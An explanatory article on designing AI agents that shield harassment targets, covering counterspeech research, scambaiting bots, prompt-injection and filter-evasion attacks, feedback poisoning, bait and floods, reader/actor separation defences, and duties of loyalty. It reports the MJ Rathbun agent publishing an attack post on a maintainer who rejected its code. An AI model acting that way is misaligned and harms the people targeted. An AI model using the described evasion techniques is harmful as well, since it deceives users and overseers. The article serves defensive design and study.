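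This work suits an agent better than most reporting does because the user can make the difficult judgement once, by confirming that an image shows her and that she didn't agree to its publication. The agent then looks for copies using a digital fingerprint of the image, and doesn't have to judge anyone's tone or intentions. Mistakes are possible, as the copyright figures show, but a false match to an exact copy should be rare, and each day of delay gives more people time to save the image. The agent can reasonably report exact copies without asking again, as long as it tells her what it has sent. Edited versions, lookalikes and newly generated fakes should go back to her, or to a friend she trusts, with the picture blurred until one of them chooses to look.

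## Should an agent reply to abusers?

A user may want a reply to make the sender stop, to show other readers that someone has challenged the abuse, or to waste an attacker's time. She may also want to avoid writing the answer herself. These purposes can conflict. A sharp answer to someone who insulted a reporter might please her readers but also provoke more abuse from the sender.

### Getting the sender to stop

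Researchers call replies that challenge hateful posts "counterspeech", and the early field experiments were promising. In 2017 the political scientist Kevin Munger published an experiment on white men who had used a racist slur against other Twitter users. Munger rebuked them from accounts that appeared to belong to white or Black men, with many followers or few. The men used the slur less after a rebuke from a white man with many followers.

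In 2021 Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Some received a reply that appealed to empathy, warned of consequences or made a joke, and the rest received none. According to *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025), a review of the evidence, only empathy consistently helped. It led more users to delete the original message and reduced xenophobic posts over the next four weeks.

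*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers. They used human-controlled accounts to reply to xenophobic tweets, in a sample of 2,102 tweets that included a control group. Of the senders encouraged to see things from a minority's perspective, 8.7% deleted the tweet, compared with 5.1% of those who received no reply, or roughly one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The senders did not post significantly less xenophobia afterwards. Of their 418 answers to the researchers' accounts, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the xenophobia or attacked the account.

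A language model can tailor each reply to the post, which ought to make the reply more persuasive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on 2,664 people who had posted hate on X. They compared replies that Llama 3 70B wrote for each post with generic, prewritten replies, and followed each person for two weeks.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
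|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The generic warning was the only reply that significantly reduced later hateful posts, by about 11%. People who received the AI-written appeal to empathy were significantly less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply. Four of the 18 main comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about one, so any one of these results could be due to chance. The results contradict the 2021 experiment, in which empathy worked and warnings did not. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile since then.

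Two studies published in 2026 are no more encouraging, although both used older data. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) had bots reply to insults on Reddit in 2019 and 2020. The prewritten replies used seven strategies, such as apologising, joking and expressing appreciation. People who received no reply posted an average of 1.14 insults in the following week, compared with 1.17 to 1.28 for those who received one, depending on the strategy. The researchers nevertheless conclude that automated replies can reduce insults, with appreciation working best. They base this on statistical models that adjust for past behaviour, in which only people who had often insulted others posted fewer insults after a reply.

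Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *Taming toxic talk*. They recruited 893 Reddit users whose toxic comments had been removed by moderators, and invited most of them to talk privately with a chatbot about their behaviour. Some were remorseful and asked for advice, but over the next month the invited users behaved no better than a control group on any measure. People who had been more toxic beforehand were also much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better, but the chatbots were already patient and capable in conversation.

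In all these experiments, the replies came from a third party, not the person under attack. Bär and colleagues excluded hateful posts that were replies to someone else, although much personal harassment arrives that way. A reply from the target is different because it shows the harasser that the message reached her, which some harassers want. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) is about predicting when a reply will lead the author of a hateful comment to return with another. An agent could use such predictions to decide when to stay silent.

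### Persuading onlookers

Replies seem more likely to influence other readers than the abuser. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 automatically generated replies to tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. The replies cut engagement by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets received an average of 0.9 likes after a perspective-based reply and 2.0 without one. The second result is shaky because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They also counted every deleted tweet as having no likes.

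In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed out of public arguments, and showed them hateful posts with a chatbot's replies. The participants found the bot credible but its reasoning shallow. Good replies encouraged some of them to join in, while others felt they could leave the job to the bot. Poor replies discouraged some and annoyed others enough that they wanted to step in. Appeals to reason generally worked better than appeals to emotion.

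Replies to onlookers don't need to be elaborate. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Plain statements of opinion without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity. Perhaps such statements are more common in discussions that were going well anyway, though the researchers used matching to reduce this problem.

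The reporter has the strongest reason to reply when someone spreads a false claim about her, such as that she invented a witness. This is a global harm, which her filter can't prevent. She could answer once on her own page and have the agent find where people repeat the claim. If the agent argued under every copy of the claim, it might draw more attention to it. Gennaro and colleagues avoided using neutral replies as a comparison partly because of this concern.

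### Wasting an attacker's time

Agents already hold long conversations with scammers. In scambaiting, someone pretends to be a potential victim to waste a scammer's time or extract information, such as the bank account the scammer uses. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a system based on language models that ran for five months. It started more than 2,600 conversations, with over 18,700 messages in total, or about seven per conversation. Only 48.7% of the scammers answered the first message. Human operators accepted around 70% of the model's drafts. *Anansi* (2026) presents a similar system for fake job offers, in which a person takes over if the model's messages start to look artificial.

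These figures show that a model can keep some scammers talking, but they don't measure how many victims this spares. The benefit may also shrink as scammers automate. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with a human and a language model, believing both to be human. They trusted the model more, and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. If a model runs the scam, keeping it talking wastes computing time rather than a person's time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) treats the contest as an arms race in which scammers' agents try to screen out baiters and baiters' agents try to get past the screening.

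Scambaiting works because it takes up time the scammer could have spent getting money from a real victim. A harasser who wants attention loses nothing by talking to the reporter's agent, and may regard every answer as a success. Without her agent to insult, the harasser might have spent the evening insulting another person, or might not have insulted anyone.

There is some evidence that dull replies discourage abusers. In the study by Foote and colleagues, people who tried to provoke chatbots often got bored and gave up because the bots stayed calm. However, these people had agreed to talk to a bot, in private, and had no audience to impress. Not replying is just as dull and carries no risk of saying the wrong thing.

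### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent's reply to a perceived slight went badly. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, closed the proposal. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, answered with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

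The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had set the agent up on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific programs. It had its own accounts and instructions to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually gave answers like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator left the agent running for six days afterwards.

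The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Another instruction was not to be an asshole. Shambaugh notes that these instructions were tame compared with the elaborate tricks people use to make models misbehave.

Nobody can verify the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media warns that people overhype such agents and that humans produced much of the activity on a social network for agents.

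Even so, the case is a warning for protective agents. An instruction not to let anyone bully the user sounds reasonable, and many targets of abuse would write something similar, but it leaves the agent to decide what counts as bullying. MJ Rathbun apparently counted an ordinary refusal. A protective agent would make the same mistake with some of the harmless messages its filter flags. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly flagged 97 messages in an ordinary week, and an agent that answered all of them would start arguments with many of the reporter's readers.

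The damage was also hard to reverse. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

### Speaking in the user's name

MJ Rathbun wrote under its own name, but if a protective agent writes as its user, people will hold her to words she may never have seen. The operators of the scambaiting system rejected about three in ten of its drafts, and they had less to lose from a clumsy sentence than a reporter does.

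An agent's reply could give away private information. If someone publishes a reporter's address and her agent replies, "Please take down my address," the reply confirms that the address is right. If the agent publicly answers a police officer who privately offered her information, it exposes a source. Telling the agent to be polite doesn't prevent either mistake, so it should never reply to posts containing private details or continue a private conversation in public.

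**Escalation between agents.** The abuser may have an agent too. Suppose the sender answers each reply with probability r, and the user's agent always answers back. The agent will then send

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

replies on average. If r is 0.5, it sends two. If r is 0.95, it sends 20. Two agents that always answer will go on until someone stops them. Nobody seems to have measured how often harassment escalates in this way, and it need not become nastier. The chatbots that Foote and colleagues used never responded in anger, though some people found them condescending. But in a public thread, even a polite exchange of 200 messages would keep the original insult in view. A limit of one reply per thread, together with a daily total, would prevent this.

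**Disclosure.** A user might prefer to hide that an agent wrote the reply, because a human voice has more influence. In Munger's experiment, the effect depended on who seemed to be speaking. Bär and colleagues gave their accounts ordinary names and had them post about things like sunsets, so their results don't show how well a reply labelled as AI-written would work.

Hiding that a reply is automated deceives everyone who reads it, and readers may notice. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people can tell AI-written counterspeech from human-written counterspeech, and warns that those who feel deceived may react badly. Personal details don't reliably make a reply seem human or more persuasive. In the paper's tests, crowdworkers found replies more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation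 and the user's past comments, but several other ways of tailoring replies made them worse.

A protective agent has an extra reason to label its replies as automated. A harasser who sees the label learns that the target may never have read the insult, which makes the abuse less rewarding.

Labelled notices could also help with false positives. The spam researchers mentioned earlier considered a filter that returned blocked email with directions for reaching a private address. The reporter's agent could tell a sender that a filter has set the message aside, and link to a form for tips and corrections. The officer would then know to try again. But abusers would also learn about the filter, so the reporter might turn the notice off during an attack.

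### Do drafts solve the problem?

An agent can draft replies and wait for the user to approve them. This usually prevents it from sending words she wouldn't have chosen, as long as she reads each draft carefully. It also slows down an exchange between two agents, because one side has to wait for a person. It may not stop the exchange, since someone who has just read an insult can easily approve an angry answer. An hour's delay before sending would probably help more than a second confirmation button.

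Approval also settles part of the question of disclosure. If the reporter has read, corrected and chosen to send a message, she can reasonably call it hers, much as if an assistant had drafted it, but not if she approves 40 drafts in two minutes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to use counterspeech written entirely by AI because it took away their voice and seemed inauthentic. The paper proposes that people write the reply with the model.

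But a user's approval does not make replies work. Bär and colleagues had people check the tone of every reply in their experiment, and the AI-written ones still did no better than not replying. As with blocks and reports, approving a draft also means looking at the abuse or a summary of it. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) reports that counterspeech can leave targets feeling more empowered, which may be reason enough to reply even if the sender never changes. It is less clear that approving a machine's draft has the same effect.

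Drafting is most useful for messages that aren't abusive. After a hard week, the reporter may have dozens of corrections, questions and kind notes to answer, along with one sweary message from a police officer. The agent can draft the routine replies and put the officer's message first for the reporter to answer herself.

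## How can abusers manipulate a protective agent?

A protective agent's job is to read hostile text all day, while most AI agents that read webpages or email encounter it only occasionally. The senders already want to hurt the user, and they often need only her username or email address to reach the agent. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. If the user is a reporter, an abuser who can steer such an agent may be able to delete her messages, block her sources or file abuse reports in her name.

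The filtering errors described earlier happen by accident, but an abuser can also write messages to cause them deliberately. Abusers can also hide instructions to the agent in a message, corrupt what the filter learns, trick the agent into punishing an innocent person, or send the user more material than she can review.

### Abuse that people can read and filters miss

Changing a few letters no longer gets much abuse past the better filters. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three established methods of altering words. At most 10% of the altered messages got past GPT-4o, but about 62% got past a small version of Google's ShieldGemma.

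Researchers placed abuse inside harmless text, such as a hotel review, and used layout and formatting to make the abusive words stand out to a human reader. Moderation systems mostly process the sequence of words and take little account of how they look on a screen. In the highest-ranked format, 92% of participants recognised the harmful content. GPT-4o caught 3% of the insults in this format on the first try, compared with 89% in plain text. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught the most, at 12%, down from 61% in plain text. With three tries per message, up to 100% got through, depending on the system.

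The 370 participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so a user skimming her replies might miss more of it. Several of the 13 systems, including GPT-4o, are also old, and newer models may do better. A quarantine filter has an advantage over a public moderation system because senders don't find out whether it hid their message. But the first-try results suggest that many abusers could get past it without that feedback.

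Some defences don't depend on understanding the text, such as Block Party's rule of quarantining messages from strangers. Ordinary software can also treat unusual formatting as a warning sign, since few readers format their tips that way.

### Instructions hidden in messages

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the user's instructions and the sender's message both reach the model as text, and the model can confuse the two. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an agent read an email that appeared to come from the user's employer, with instructions to delete emails for security reasons. The agent deleted the user's emails without checking first. If the user were being harassed, those emails could be evidence of the harassment.

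Anthropic has since added two main defences to its browser agent. One scans content for likely attacks before the model acts on it, and the other compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* and the Fable 5.1 system card give success rates for attacks with and without added defences:

| Test | Model | Without added defences | With them |
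|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, August 2025 | Claude (pilot version) | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Browser, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, with defences from November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Browser, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Browser, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Coding, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show a steady trend, but newer browser agents are clearly much harder to hijack. The coding result is worse because Anthropic used a much stronger attacker, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Without the added defences, this attacker succeeded only when Anthropic's other safeguards had passed the request to an older model. This matters for protective agents because their developers may use small or old models to reduce the cost of reading thousands of messages.

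Success rates per attempt can also understate the risk, because a harasser can keep trying. In an earlier version of the coding test, 2.05% of attempts succeeded with defences on, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would have been 1 − 0.9795²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so some scenarios evidently resist repeated attempts.

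Attackers succeed even more often when they learn from failed attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models acting as browser agents against attacks collected from real webpages. Used unchanged, the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When software revised each failed attack based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Tests that use only known attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would resist a determined abuser. OpenAI's published test of GPT-5.5 used only known attacks, according to VentureBeat.

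Attackers also found it easier to change an agent's answer than to make it change data. Against Sonnet 5, 41% of attacks on its answers succeeded, compared with 8% of attacks that required it to change data. The higher rate matters for a protective agent because an abuser may only want it to describe a threat as harmless.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025, later updated with newer models) tested attacks on email agents. Crude injected orders succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time, but emails that gave the agent a false reason to act succeeded in 73.5% of 480 attempts. In tests with dummy mailboxes, the researchers hijacked all 63 email applications they tried, in fewer than two attempts on average.

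Generic warnings in the prompt and detectors for suspicious text left the attack's success rate at about 70%. Rules about which tools the agent could use for a given task cut it to 27%. The best defence checked the email's claim with the mail provider, then checked whether the action fitted the user's request. It stopped every attack, but the researchers had designed it for this particular attack, so it may do worse against others.

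Asking a model to look for attacks isn't enough, partly because a model can detect an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in a separate test. Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at this, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Webpages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels, so the rate for personal messages may be lower.

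The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also cites OpenAI's December 2025 admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers of protective agents should plan on the assumption that it won't be.

### False feedback

An abuser can't press the reporter's "hide" button, but can influence which messages she presses it on. Consider PRISM's learning rule, described earlier, which moves a threshold towards the score of each message the user hides. If the threshold starts at t and she hides n messages that all score s, it ends up at

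s + (t − s) × (1 − α)ⁿ

where α is the weight the filter gives to each new decision. Suppose her threshold for insults is 0.6 and α is 0.1. Ten cruel but politely worded messages reach her, each with a score of 0.3, and she hides them all. Her threshold falls to about 0.40. The filter now hides messages that score between 0.4 and 0.6, which she used to receive, and some of those will be from angry readers with something useful to tell her. The abuser doesn't need to know any of the scores, because only messages below the threshold reach her inbox.

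Abusers can train a filter that learns from several people to let abuse through. If a community model uses the majority vote of five raters, an abuser with three fake accounts among them can teach it that a particular insult is harmless. A former partner who still has the user's password could do the same to a private filter.

To guard against this, the agent can keep a set of perhaps 50 harmless messages that the user would have wanted to see. It tests each updated filter on this set before adopting it. If the update would hide more than a few of the messages, the agent asks the user about the change. It can also limit how far a threshold moves in a day, so that one evening of abuse doesn't change the filter too much.

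### Bait

In a bait attack, an abuser tricks the agent into acting against someone else. An abuser could open an account in the police officer's name and send the reporter threats from it. Blocking the fake account would do little harm, but if her agent searches for the officer by name and blocks or reports his real account, she loses a source and he faces a false accusation. The agent should act only on the account that sent the message, which it should identify from the platform's records. This doesn't help if the abuser has taken over the officer's real account.

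An abuser could also try to get lawful material removed. The abuser might message a reporter's agent, claim that a news photograph is a fake intimate image of her, and ask the agent to file a removal request. A platform might comply without much checking because of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline. An agent is much harder to trick this way if it can only request removal of exact copies of images its user has confirmed.

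Bait becomes more dangerous when many people use the same agent. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Suppose 10,000 users' agents read the same public post, and it tricks 0.3% of them into reporting an innocent person. The platform would receive 30 reports about that person from 30 real accounts, which would look like independent complaints. A success rate that seems safe for one user can produce the mass reporting that abusers otherwise have to organise themselves.

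Bait can also harm the user. An abuser who tricked the reporter's agent into filing enough unfounded notices could trigger the Digital Services Act's misuse rule against her and leave her unable to report a post when she needed to.

### Floods

Abusers can flood an agent with messages to use up the user's time or money, without having to fool the filter. Suppose that automated accounts send the reporter 50,000 messages over a weekend, and that her threat detector wrongly flags 1% of them. Checking the 500 false alarms at 30 seconds each would take her more than four hours, and a real threat could be anywhere among them. PEN America counts state-sponsored "cyber-armies" among online abusers, and they would have the means to do this.

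Abusers can also exploit a tired user who approves the agent's requests without reading them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also notes this danger. An abuser could provoke hundreds of justified requests to block accounts and slip in one to block an innocent person.

Reading a flood of messages also costs money. In tests by Chen and colleagues, leading models cost between about $19 and $181 per 1,000 webpages, while a small detector the researchers trained cost about 18 cents. Messages are shorter and cheaper to process than webpages, but given the price difference, it probably still makes sense to use a cheap filter first and save the expensive model for doubtful cases. The agent can also group near-identical messages so that the user reviews them once, and let known contacts skip the queue. The user should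 decide beforehand what happens if the budget runs out. Quarantining unread messages from strangers is probably safer than letting them all through, as long as the user knows they haven't been checked for threats.

### Separating reading from acting

The most reliable defences assume that some attacks will fool the model, and limit what it can do when that happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. For a protective agent, the design could work like this:

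1. A reader model receives one message at a time. It can't use the account, see the user's contacts or send anything.
2. The reader returns one label from a fixed list, such as "harmless", "insult", "threat", "private information" or "unsure". Software changes any other answer to "unsure".
3. A separate component, written in ordinary code, looks up the label in a table of permitted actions. It gets the sender's identity from the platform, never from the message.
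4. The same component limits the number and kind of actions, for example to 30 mutes a day and no deletions.
5. Before an irreversible action, it waits for the user to approve the exact account and the exact text of any report.
6. It logs every message, label, action and approval in a file that the reader can't change.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then get a malicious file mislabelled as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent send them other files.

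*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows with computer-checked proofs that it matters when an agent's tools are restricted. The agent should lose access to any tools that a hidden instruction could misuse before it reads its first untrusted message, and should not regain access during that task. If it loses access afterwards, an injected instruction can use those tools in the meantime. The main proof assumes that each injection triggers only one action, and it covers leaks of private data but not other kinds of hijacking.

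Dongol also shows why the user must approve the exact action. Suppose she approves a reply, but the software records this only as permission to send one message. A hidden instruction can use up that permission to send her private data, and the software then blocks the reply she wanted. If she approves the exact text, the software will refuse to send anything else.

A model that reads one message at a time will tend to miss abuse that is spread across many messages. Ordinary code can partly compensate by counting senders and the labels the model gives to messages. For example, three hundred insults in an hour indicate an attack, regardless of their content.

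### One hostile message

Suppose the reporter receives a message that appears to praise her article, but its formatting reveals a threat to meet her outside her office on Thursday. The message also contains a hidden instruction for the agent to report the police officer for harassment and then delete the message.

Before any model reads the message, the software saves an exact copy with the sender's account and the time. In the worst case, the reader model then follows the hidden instruction, but it can only return an answer and can't report or delete anything. "Report the officer" isn't on the list of labels, so the software records "unsure", quarantines the message and sends it to the reporter or a trusted friend for review. The officer is unaffected, and the reporter still has the evidence.

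A cleverer attacker would ask for a label that is on the list. If the reader labels the message "harmless", it goes to the reporter's inbox, where she has to read something frightening but at least learns of the threat for Thursday. The label "insult" is worse because it sends the message to quarantine without an alert, and she may never see it. Mislabelling an invoice does little damage, but mislabelling a threat can be all an attacker needs to do harm. The design therefore protects the reporter's account much better than it protects her from missing a warning.

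A second reader could help by checking a screenshot of the message as she would see it. If the two readers disagree, the software can label the message "unsure". When Chen and colleagues gave a model three text versions of each page and counted an attack as found if the model flagged any version, the share it found rose from 74% to 88%. Screenshots are less dependable. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 79% with screenshots, close to its best text score of 83%, but GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78% to 38%. A developer would need to test the second reader on screenshots of real abuse, and each extra disagreement means another message for somebody to check.

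The log is also a risk because it contains the hostile text. If the reporter later asks a more powerful agent to summarise the week's abuse, that agent could carry out the hidden instruction. A model without permissions should therefore write the summary too, and the software should disable any links in it, since a link can carry private data out of the account.

### The cost of letting the agent act unasked

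The more the agent may do without asking, the more an abuser gains by steering it:

| What the agent may do unasked | What an abuser could gain |
|---|---|
| Sort messages | A threat goes unseen, or a useful message disappears into quarantine |
| Mute accounts | The user stops hearing from people she trusts |
| Block accounts | Innocent people find that she has shut them out |
| Delete messages | Evidence disappears |
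| File reports | She accuses an innocent person and may lose access to the notice system |
| Send messages | Private information leaves her account, or she appears to say something she never wrote |

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take helps most when the user can undo those actions. With a limit of 30 mutes a day, an abuser who fully controls the reader's labels can silence at most 30 accounts a day, and the user can restore them from the log. But a limit of one police report a day would still allow a serious false accusation.

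Strict separation also makes an agent less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted content away from the part of the agent that plans its actions. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but the agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks under attack, down from 70% to 32.5%. With another defence, PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of the tasks.

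A filter that only sorts messages should lose much less than this, because it needs no powerful tools after reading a message. Replying is the hardest task to protect, since the agent has to read what an abuser wrote and then send something back. It also has the weakest evidence of benefit, so there is little reason to let an agent reply without being asked.

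## Whose interests does the agent serve, and who answers for it?

On the night her story appears, the reporter tells her agent, "Hide everything hostile." She wants an evening without insults. But by morning she would also want to know that somebody threatened to come to her office, and that a police officer sent her information, even if the message was rude. An agent that followed her instruction literally would hide both messages.

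People who act for others have always had to interpret incomplete instructions, and agency law, which governs such relationships, allows for this. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. For example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. By this standard, the reporter's agent should hide the insults but alert her to the threat, because almost anyone in her position would want the warning.

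That guess could be wrong. She may have asked her editor to watch for threats overnight because she can't face another alert. In that case, an agent that simply followed orders would serve her better.

### When should an agent object?

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) considers when an AI system should refuse its user's instructions. One of its examples is a writing assistant that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, is more cautious, arguing that an agent could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts but should otherwise give advice and respect the user's choice. Erickson suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on the user alone or on other people.

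Whether a protective agent should obey its user depends mostly on who would be harmed. If the reporter insists on hiding threats, the agent should object once, explain why, and then obey. If she tells it to report everyone in her quarantine folder, it should refuse, because in an ordinary week most of them have done nothing wrong. It could offer to prepare reports on the real threats instead.

Some of a user's orders mainly harm her later. At two in the morning, she might tell the agent to delete every abusive message, including evidence she would need for the police. The agent could hide the messages at once and wait a day before deleting them. She could also instruct the agent in advance to always tell her editor about threats, whatever she says during an attack. She would still need a way to cancel that rule, perhaps after a similar delay.

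People who have been harassed have usually had plenty of advice about what they should read, so they will stop using an agent that objects too often.

### Divided loyalty

An agent can also understand its user well and still serve somebody else. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The user of an abuse filter is always in this position, because the filter's job is to hide content from her.

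A prompt that mildly encourages language models to favour a company is often enough to make them do so. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models recommend flights, with a prompt that encouraged but didn't require them to favour sponsoring airlines. More than half the time, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 28% of the time, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship in 98% of cases. Newer models may behave better.

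Users can protect themselves to some extent. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a thirty-token instruction from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful. But a user has to suspect a conflict of interest before she can guard against it. That is harder when an agent filters her messages than when it books her flights, because she can compare flight prices but never sees the messages it hides.

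The conflicts of interest that arise depend partly on how a protective agent's developer makes money. If the agent carries advertising, the developer benefits from knowing what upsets its users. Four workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) examined a hypothetical free chatbot that used intimate disclosures to target advertisements. They worried that people who admitted to gambling problems would see casino promotions. A protective agent's rules would give advertisers an even more convenient list of weaknesses. For example, the rule "Hide comments about my weight" would be useful to a company selling diet pills.

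Charging users makes them the customers, which helps, but it creates other problems. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a better free plan reduces what people will pay for the premium one. A developer offering both might therefore give a worse filter to people who can't pay. The developer also has to persuade subscribers to renew, and an obvious way is to show them how many abusive messages the agent has hidden. In the reporter's ordinary week, that counter would read 151, when the true number was 54. A stricter filter would make the count look even more impressive. The developer should instead estimate the number from a random check of the quarantine folder.

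Data is another temptation, since the quarantine folder may contain confidential messages from sources. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as personal agents on platforms whose aims conflicted with the user's. The platforms' requests for data and the users' own consent rules mattered more than biased rankings of options. A checklist or a firewall closed at most a small part of the gap between these models and a simple rule-based agent. This is another reason to have ordinary code decide what data may leave the user's account.

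### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. Erickson notes that chatbots currently owe their users no such duty and proposes extending it to the companies that design and deploy chatbots.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) works out what this would require of developers whose assistants people rely on over long periods. Under the duty of loyalty, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. The developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the product. If neither works, it must stop the activity.

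Lange adds duties of care, good faith and candour. Care includes looking for harms that are visible only across many users. A developer could look for the dialect bias described earlier, though Lange concedes that this requires closer observation of users. Candour includes giving users advance notice of important changes and time to adjust. Block Party's users got one day's notice that their filters would stop, although the company had little control over the timing.

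Lange reports that legal scholars have objected to broader proposals of this type, arguing that the conflict of interest is built into the companies' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the fiduciary label could crowd out stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duties to long-term assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation. That doesn't remove the conflict, and Lange accepts that it is hard with current methods to separate engagement from what developers train their models to do.

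Some of these duties can at least be tested. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can look for in an agent's log. The table adapts them to a protective agent:

| Duty | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent shows a sponsor's message that the user's rules would hide |
| Obedience | It blocks an account without the approval she requires |
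| Confidentiality | Its report or reply reveals her address or a source |
| Candour | Its summary misstates what a message said |
| Diligence | A platform ignores a report about her published address, and the agent doesn't follow up |

### Agent advocates

A duty of loyalty restrains companies that have a conflict of interest. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, prefer agents that don't answer to such companies.

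They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both. They describe today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and determine what the two sides can do. A "platform agent" would extend this power to everything a person does online. An "agent advocate" would represent only its user and could run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

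Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to prevail by default. Platforms already have the users and the data, have spent billions on AI, and want to keep rivals out. Their agents could make surveillance and manipulation more personal, and would be difficult to leave. If the reporter switched agents, she would have to teach the new one what she regards as abuse. They propose three remedies:

1. Governments should support capable open models and affordable computing power, so that advocates don't depend on a platform's model.
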